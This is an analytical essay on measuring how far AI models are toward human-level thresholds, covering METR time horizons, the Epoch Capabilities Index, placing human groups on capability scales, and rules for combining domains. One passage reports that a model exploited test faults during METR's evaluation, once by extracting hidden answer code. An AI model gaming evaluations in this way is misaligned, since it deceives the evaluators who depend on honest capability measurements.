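When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time, Time Horizon 1.1. Locating the 50% point requires both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, and the suite had few tasks long enough that the best models failed them. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February, METR (2026) was already describing it as nearly saturated.

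Near saturation, METR's measure becomes very uncertain rather than bunching the best models together. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains this with the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Across that interval, with the baseline and threshold used above, P runs from 3% to 40% in hours and from 56% to 88% in log-hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

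The task lengths are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. Cheating also made the horizon hard to measure in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

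Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. It is also unclear what such a task should contain. According to a note published by METR (2026), most month-long human projects require collaboration, whereas every task in the suite is self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none. The suite has no tasks that would distinguish these cases.

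METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks that would take people far longer to complete, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The 16-hour limit applies to the older suite, so we can't use it to judge how far the new one can measure.

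### Lewis's case against any scale of capability

More tasks would make the horizon more precise, but Lewis's objection would remain. He argues that nobody has a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in AI capability, either in general or in a single field such as mathematics.

He divides the inference from a score to a capability into two steps. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose connections can preserve the order of scores, since someone who scores higher is probably better at mathematics, but the distances between scores are preserved only if both connections are almost exact. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

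Sometimes both connections are close enough for ratios to be meaningful, as in sprinting, where a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. In football, running speed also matters and is easy to measure on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer.

Hours have equal steps and a true zero, but Lewis argues that time horizons still have the problem, because the horizon is roughly the exponential of the raw score on METR's tasks, with each 6 percentage points of score corresponding to one doubling. The range of task lengths can explain a figure of about 6 points. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over the doublings from one second to 30 hours, and a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, or 16.7 doublings of one second, so each doubling of the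 horizon adds 100/16.7, or 6 points. The real tasks are less evenly spread and real models fail some short ones, so the close match is partly luck.

This doesn't make the exponential growth an artefact, and Lewis doesn't claim that it does. METR measured how long people took, and models could have failed tasks in a pattern unrelated to those times. Lewis proposes that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. A mathematics problem that a doctoral student can do in an afternoon might take someone without the training many weeks. If he is right, the logarithm of the time measures the difficulty, and a horizon that keeps doubling corresponds to steady growth in ability. He cites research finding that the logarithms of the times people take on test questions are roughly normally distributed, which fits his explanation but hardly proves it.

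Lewis also argues that treating capability as proportional to the horizon leads to absurd results. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain would then be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade is 1.3, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its measurement was very uncertain. At the 80% success rate, the gain in minutes is only 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that doubles at a steady pace eventually produces comparisons like these, so the argument doesn't depend on one model.

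A scale that suits METR's tasks might not suit other work. The METR note reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A constant gap between kinds of work would matter little on a log scale, because dividing every horizon by 40 leaves the number of doublings between any two models unchanged, but a growing gap would matter more. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, a doubling on the benchmark corresponds to less than a doubling in that work.

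### Choosing a scale anyway

A log scale is a reasonable choice when a quantity grows by multiplication. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length whether the chains were short or long to begin with, so equal proportional cuts in the error rate appear as equal distances in log-hours. This is only a rough model of METR's tasks, because real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes.

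One reader of Lewis's essay goes further and says that time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index (which Lewis objects to separately) express the same thing in different units. Exponential growth in one would then be linear growth in the other. That may well be true, but it leaves open which measure's equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

Another reader objects that temperature scales are conventions too. One could treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, and for some purposes that would make sense. Lewis hopes that AI measurement might follow the history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists took a long time to reach a common scale by improving their theories and instruments together. But early thermometers disagreed by small amounts. P is 10% in hours and 71% in log-hours, which is a much larger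 disagreement, and there is no theory of capability yet to settle it.

The claim that models have made at least 8.1 of the 11.5 doublings between GPT-4's horizon and one month avoids the dispute, because it is about METR's tasks and its truth doesn't depend on what capability is. The claim that AI is 71% of the way to doing a month's work is stronger, because it also assumes that every doubling covers an equal share of the distance.

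Claims about order are safer still, because they stay true under any increasing transformation. If a model's score exceeds the human threshold in percentages, it also does so in log-odds and on every other scale that keeps the order. Lewis thinks that people can also rank some gaps by size without a unit. Most would agree, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. If the gap between a baseline and a model is clearly larger than the gap between the model and the threshold, the model is more than halfway to the threshold, even though nobody can say whether P is 0.6 or 0.9.

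Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, and a dollar is the same unit everywhere on the scale. He grants that the figures lag behind what models can do, and that subsidised prices and investment among AI companies can distort them. Extrapolating from revenue is also unreliable. A reader who likes revenue as a measure notes that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue alone would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

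Measuring progress in money still leaves a choice between a plain scale and a logarithmic one. If an industry's revenue has grown from $1 billion to $30 billion and the threshold is $1 trillion, P is 3% in dollars and 49% in log-dollars. But the choice is easier with money, because people usually know which question they are asking. A finance minister who wants to know how much of the $1 trillion is there to tax so far would use dollars and get 3%, while an investor who wants to know how many more doublings it would take would use log-dollars and find that revenue is about halfway to the threshold.

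## A common capability scale with people placed on it

A benchmark can measure progress only within the range of ability its questions cover. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model one score.

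### How the Rosetta Stone method works

The method gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for its time horizons.

Unlike METR, Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from how well AI models do on a benchmark. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. With a larger α, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

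Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, but overlapping results make it possible to work them out. Suppose that model X takes only an easy test, model Z takes only a hard one, and model Y takes both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | 50% |

Assume for now that α is 1 for both tests, and set the easy test's difficulty at 0.

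1. X scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0.
2. Y scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1.
3. Y scores 27% on the hard test, so that test is one unit above Y, at 2.
4. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 2.

Z is therefore two units more capable than X, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score 88% on the easy test.

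Y's results alone aren't enough to determine α, the steepness of the hard test. If α were 2, Y's score of 27% would imply a difficulty of 1.5 for that test, and Z's capability would also be 1.5. Scores from a second model on both tests would determine α. If that model scored 88% on the easy test, it should score 50% on the hard one when α is 1, and 73% when α is 2.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since these add little overlap. They then fitted every C, D and α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation didn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

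The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every α. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Their choice of benchmark doesn't affect P.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of its errors reveal specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography test with images. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that a test is hard but give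 little information about how hard.

Capability on this scale is closely related to METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues find that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.8 minutes, against METR's 3.5, and GPT-5 about 180 minutes, against METR's 137. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. This supports the suggestion by Lewis's reader that the two measures are much the same thing in different units, at least over the range that both cover.

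Epoch AI has changed the calculation since the paper. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of one best estimate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other model relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Two of them, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML, have the same difficulty but very different steepness. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

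GPT-4 scores 126 in Epoch AI's table (90% interval 121 to 130), and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162 (159 to 166). Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and treats its scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but Lewis disputes this.

### Human groups as if they were models

The ECI has no human threshold, because only AI models have scores on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the Rosetta data by treating each human group as another model. It entered each group's published benchmark scores and estimated the group's capability from the fit. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, had an estimated capability of 2.81. For each of the other groups in the table, P is the share of the distance from the average human to that group that GPT-5 had closed.

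| Group | Capability | Scores available | P for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 2 or 3 | (baseline) |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | 228% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | 114% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | 93% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | 57% |

For the top performer, the calculation is

P = (2.81 − 0.55) / (4.53 − 0.55) = 2.26 / 3.98 ≈ 0.57.

So GPT-5 had passed the domain experts, had nearly reached the committee, and was a little over halfway from the average human to the top performer. (The original paper's 2.65 for GPT-5 can't replace 2.81 in this formula, because the Lab fitted the scale again with different benchmarks.)

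The threshold at 4.53 is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a top player's 90% on GeoBench and one Olympiad medallist's 90% on the hardest level of MATH, so the "top performer" combines two people with different talents. The curve is also nearly flat at high scores, so a few points change the estimated capability a lot. If the threshold came from a single test with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1, a score of 90% would put the top performer at 4.20 and GPT-5's P at 62%. P would be 71% with a score of 85% and 51% with a score of 95%.

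The committee's position on the scale is hardly better supported. One of its two scores is the 35% that teams of mathematicians achieved together on FrontierMath. The other is 79.6% on a set of finance tasks, which is how often human experts agreed with one another.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models are much more capable. The Lab places Claude 3 Opus just above the skilled generalist, at roughly 1.54. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, so 23.5 ECI points correspond to about 1.27 of the Lab's units. Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 ECI points above GPT-5, or about 0.67 units, which would put it near 3.48 and its P at about 74%. The conversion is rough because the two scales use different benchmarks, but it suggests that the best models had passed the committee by the middle of 2026.

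### Why the Lab removed eight benchmarks

These results leave out eight of the original 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. The Lab describes them as deliberately easy for people and hard for AI. (It lists TriviaQA among the human scores it kept as well, which is why the table gives "2 or 3" for the average human.)

When the Lab keeps all the benchmarks, the average human ranks above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts, because the method infers difficulty from AI scores. Suppose the best models, with a capability of 2.8, score 50% on a visual puzzle test. The test then has a difficulty of 2.8. If ordinary people score 95% on it and its steepness is 1, their capability is 2.8 + 2.94, or about 5.7. Experts who score 81% on a science test with a difficulty of 2 have a capability of only 3.5. Nothing in the data corrects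 this, because researchers mostly gave the puzzles to ordinary people and the science questions to people with advanced degrees.

To test this explanation, the Lab filled in missing scores by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% on any benchmark where average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seems right. The Lab suspects this is because nobody has tested average people on the hard benchmarks.

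Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for measuring progress in technical and scientific work. But they include many of the tests on which people did best compared with AI, so the 57% doesn't measure progress across all mental abilities. The Lab said it planned to add more dimensions.

### Four abilities instead of one

The Lab finished a version with four abilities at the end of August 2026. For each person or model, the expected score on a benchmark is

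score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D).

Here g is the score from guessing, A₁ to A₄ are the test-taker's abilities, and w₁ to w₄ are positive weights that reflect how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The method is Bayesian, as in the current ECI, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability.

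The average test-taker has only about six scores, and 94% of the possible results are missing, which leaves very little data for so many unknowns. On the Lab's first attempt, separate runs of the calculation gave different answers, so the Lab added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of people, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the one before.

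The new version assumes a strict ordering of the groups, so experts can no longer rank below average people, but the data still determine the size of the gaps between groups. The version with both assumptions predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

The Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
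|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but without recent results |

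The models' lead over people in science is doubtful. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, domain experts score 43% and the best model scores 81%. But every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on scientific ability, including models that are clearly not good scientists. The Lab concludes that these tests reward broad recall more than research skill. The human lead in legacy question answering is equally doubtful, because the eight benchmarks that mainly define that ability have no results for models released after mid-2024.

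Six of the Lab's ten runs support the placements in the table. The other four fit the scores equally well but put the human groups 2.7 units lower on average in agentic capabilities, so that the best models have passed or nearly passed all of them. In those runs the models are still below average people in fluid intelligence. The existing data therefore can't settle even which groups the models have passed. (The Lab also projects crossing dates, mostly in 2027 and 2028 for the groups still ahead.)

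### ADeLe: difficulty from the questions themselves

A model's ECI can change when other models or benchmarks enter the data, even if its own results stay the same. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a framework by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, avoids this by rating the difficulty of each question from its content. Most of its 18 scales cover mental skills, such as attention and reasoning, or knowledge of a field. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is what they learn in high school, and level 5 is what they learn in graduate study or beyond. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, predicting the path of a thrown ball in a light wind is level 3.

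Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question on all 18 scales, and people checked a sample of the ratings. The researchers then gave the questions to AI models. A model's score on a scale is 4 if it would correctly answer roughly half of the questions that are level 4 on that scale and no higher on any other. The score doesn't change when other models are tested. In the researchers' tests, the ratings predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly at least as well as other methods did, and more reliably for unfamiliar kinds of questions.

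The Policy Lab combined the 18 scales into ten groups and plotted the scores of 21 models against their release dates. The best models had passed level 5 in all ten groups. To compare models with people, the Lab used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, and the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who answered each one correctly. To represent someone in the top fifth, it constructed an imaginary student who gets a question right if at least 20% of real students do. Models passed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible.

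Unlike the imaginary student, real students in the top fifth miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. The scores at the top are uncertain because no question is rated above level 5, so the Lab had to judge the strongest models by how reliably they answer questions that are too easy for them. The questions involve only text and no tools, and the 21 models include no version of Claude.

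ADeLe also has trouble scoring models that are much better at some things than others. Suppose a question is level 4 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural sciences. A model that is excellent at mathematics fails the question because it doesn't know the physics. ADeLe counts the failure against the model's mathematics and leaves the question out when it calculates the model's natural-science score.

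### Lewis's objections to the index

Lewis argues that the distances between ECI scores come from the curve that Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a baseline of 50% and a threshold of 98.2%, a model that scores 88.1% has closed half of the distance on the logistic curve, but 56% on the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Both curves are S-shaped and may fit the same data about equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the overall picture of progress would look much the same.

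He is more concerned that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Test makers design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models over narrower and narrower ranges of ability, scores on the new tests would keep rising quickly, and the method could detect the slowdown only by assuming a shared curve shape. Without that assumption, it can rank the models but can't measure the distances between them.

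### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later reported that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI and other companies train to work through a problem at length before answering.

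Ho and colleagues' test for an acceleration is not very strict. When they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of the doubling they required for a detection.

Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could explain part of the acceleration. From 2024 onward, many new tests covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose a new model raises its reasoning score from 50 to 90 and its score on everything else from 50 to 60. An index that weights the two equally rises by 25 points, while one that is 80% reasoning rises by 34. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which fits his explanation, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

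He thinks METR's time horizons may have a similar fault. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while most of the others take a series of actions, any of which can go wrong. If a model improves from 95% to 99% on single actions, its success rate on a task with 20 of them rises from 36% to 82%. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration once models have mastered the short tasks. In that case, the time horizons wouldn't be independent evidence of the acceleration in the ECI.

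Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the best evidence for a real change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

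The mathematics index partly addresses Lewis's objection, because a growing share of mathematics and programming tests can't distort an index that contains only mathematics. Lewis replies that only one of its tests dates from before 2024, and that the newer ones are steeper. The fourth measure, from an updated WeirdML, shows no acceleration. This supports Lewis, because a single benchmark should be less affected by changes in the mix of tests. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

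ADeLe's scales don't depend on which models fail a question, and the Policy Lab saw almost entirely straight trends on them. This is evidence against a general acceleration, but it is weak because the Lab judged the trends largely by eye, using only 21 models.

The evidence for a real acceleration is stronger in mathematics and programming than in general ability. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, noting that companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can check.

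The dispute affects estimates of speed much more than it affects P. In April 2024 the best models were at about 1.6 on the Lab's scale. Suppose the whole acceleration is an artefact, so that every distance above 1.6 is 1.95 times too long. GPT-5 would then have closed

(1.05 + 1.21 / 1.95) / (1.05 + 2.93 / 1.95) ≈ 0.65

of the distance from the average human to the top performer, instead of 0.57. The measured rate of progress since 2024 would fall by almost half.

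METR has reported signs of another acceleration, this time at Anthropic. It estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI with many internal benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a third-party page titled *Epoch AI*.

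In a rough check using Epoch AI's public table, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year, 1.7 times as fast, from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the best score from any company rose by only about 15 points a year between August 2025 and June 2026, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI reports for the whole period since September 2024. Some of Anthropic's faster progress on the public index was therefore catching up with OpenAI.

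## Many domains: selection, weighting and combination

In the ECI and the Policy Lab's scale, a statistical fit determines how much each test counts. The alternative is to calculate P separately for each domain and then combine the results by a stated rule. The overall figure then depends on which domains are included, how they are weighted and which rule combines them. As shown below, the same four values of P can give an overall figure anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85.

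### Where a list of domains comes from

One source of domains is psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century giving people batteries of mental tests and studying which results rise and fall together. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory sorts the abilities behind those results into broad groups such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and most modern IQ tests follow it. *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten domains from this theory, while Burnell and colleagues compiled ten from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Such a list includes abilities that an AI company might not think of testing, such as remembering today what a user said yesterday.

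It leaves out most professional know-how, and usually physical skill. It also leaves out abilities that people don't have, such as sensing the surroundings with lasers, an example from Burnell and colleagues. Because the groups come from differences among people, they may not suit programs whose abilities correlate differently. Ideas about which abilities matter also change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova points out that people once saw knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence, and that encyclopedias and the internet made it less impressive.

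A list of domains can also come from occupations, as in OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44. This ties the measure to paid work, and wages are a natural choice of weights. But an occupational list omits unpaid work, and GDPval's also omits manual work. Occupational lists miss important abilities that are nobody's job, such as the ability to engineer a pandemic virus, which *A Definition of AGI* treats as a milestone separate from AGI.

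Using existing tests is easiest, but they are a biased sample. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy for companies to train on. The nine benchmarks METR examined mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

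### How much one domain can vary

Time horizons may vary widely even within software engineering. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that models have a 50% time horizon about 20 times as long on one kind of software task as on METR's suite. These tasks need no new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. As of 1 March 2026, the researcher put the horizon on them somewhere between a month and several years. He had expected a gap of about 4 times, and considers one of well over 100 times plausible. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

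He says the horizons are long on such tasks because a model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as the budget lasts, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the attempt. It also helps that such work is the easiest to train models on.

The figures are one person's tentative estimates, based partly on his own trials, and he doesn't reveal what the tasks were. In two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, with low code quality. On a hard problem in AI research, they completed the equivalent of between a few days and a little over a week of human work.

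The estimates matter for P even though they are rough guesses. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, at about 12 hours. The table uses the earlier log-hours scale, with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes as the baseline and one working month as the threshold for every kind of task.

| Kind of software task | Horizon | P |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work at AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | 53 to 58% |
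| METR's suite | 12 hours | 67% |
| Easily checked, no new ideas needed | 240 hours | 105% |

A report that scores "software engineering" as one domain could therefore put the same model a little over halfway to the threshold or past it, depending on which tasks the report includes.

Differences between fields can be larger still. In July 2025, METR compared domains and found that the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, contest mathematics and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were much shorter but growing about as fast, which left them roughly two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter than another takes about 23 months to reach the longer one's current level. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. Over 20 months, a horizon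 that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the ratio between it and Tesla's would grow 16-fold.

Some domains have no meaningful time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR concluded that video length hardly measures difficulty, so human time can't serve as the common unit for every domain. METR's whole comparison is more than a year old, and it is rough because METR had to estimate many task lengths and often had only an overall score for each model.

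### Five rules for one profile

Suppose a model has P values of 1.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 in four domains. The profile is jagged, with the model well past the threshold in one domain and barely above the baseline in another. There are at least five reasonable ways to summarise it.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1.4 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.85 | How far along is the model on average, if a surplus in one domain can pay for a shortfall in another? |
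| Mean capped at 1 | (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.75 | How much of the total distance to the thresholds has the model covered? |
| Capped geometric mean | (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.55 | How far along is it, if doubling P counts the same in every domain? |
| Minimum | smallest of the four | 0.10 | How far along is its weakest domain? |
| Share of thresholds passed | 2 / 4 | 50% | In how many domains has it reached the target? |

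The rules also measure improvement differently. If the model goes from 0.1 to 0.2 in its weakest domain, the capped mean rises by only 0.025, the geometric mean rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and the minimum doubles. If it goes from 0.9 to 1.0 in the third domain instead, the capped mean rises by the same 0.025, the geometric mean barely changes, and the minimum doesn't change, but the share of thresholds passed rises from 50% to 75%. A company that wants to show rapid progress could choose whichever rule favours its latest model.

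Unlike the other measures, the share of thresholds passed stays the same on any scale that keeps scores in order, because it depends only on whether each score is above its threshold. The two arithmetic means assume that a tenth of the distance in one domain is worth as much as a tenth of the distance in another.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on where the baseline is. Suppose a test maker adopts a slightly higher baseline in the weakest domain, and P there drops from 0.10 to 0.05. The capped mean falls only from 0.75 to 0.74, but the geometric mean falls from 0.55 to 0.46. If the model scores exactly at the baseline in one domain, the geometric mean is zero regardless of its scores in the others, and if it scores below the baseline, the geometric mean is undefined.

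Even with equal weights, the capped mean depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting the weakest domain into two, with a P of 0.1 in both halves, lowers the capped mean from 0.75 to 0.62. Splitting the strongest domain instead raises it to 0.80. Neither split changes the minimum, although a split can lower it if one half is weaker than the other.

### When strength can make up for weakness

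The choice among these rules depends partly on whether ability in one domain can substitute for ability in another, which varies with the work. Suppose a firm has four separate kinds of task, one for each domain. It can give the model the tasks it does well and keep people for the rest, so weakness in one domain doesn't make the model less useful in the others. A capped mean or a count of thresholds describes this situation fairly well.

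Now suppose that one project needs all four abilities in turn, and the model's chances of getting through the four stages are 99%, 99%, 95% and 10%. If the stages are independent, it finishes the project 9% of the time. Making the first three stages perfect would raise that only to 10%, so the minimum is the better guide here. METR similarly argues that when and how fast whole economies are automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills that machines acquire.

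A model can sometimes use a strength to work around a weakness, which *A Definition of AGI* calls a "capability contortion". A model that can't store new memories can instead reread a long record of the project each time it works on it. This is slow and expensive, and it fails on projects that build up days or weeks of material. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet, but search doesn't help it learn from its own private experience. Redwood Research describes models that had poor judgement about what was worth doing. The researcher using them often compensated by making them do far more work, much of it of low value.

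These workarounds make each domain harder to score. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, since that is how people use them. But they acknowledge that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers.

Using the plain mean requires the strongest assumption about substitution between domains, because any surplus above the threshold counts. A pocket calculator with a P of 1,000 in arithmetic and 0 in three other domains has a plain mean of 250 but a capped mean of 0.25. The plain mean makes sense only if the surplus helps cover the shortfall, as when a model saves people so much time on one task that they can do the others themselves.

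### *A Definition of AGI* and its ten domains

The best-known attempt to put a single percentage on progress toward AGI uses a capped mean. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten domains at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

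| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
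| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
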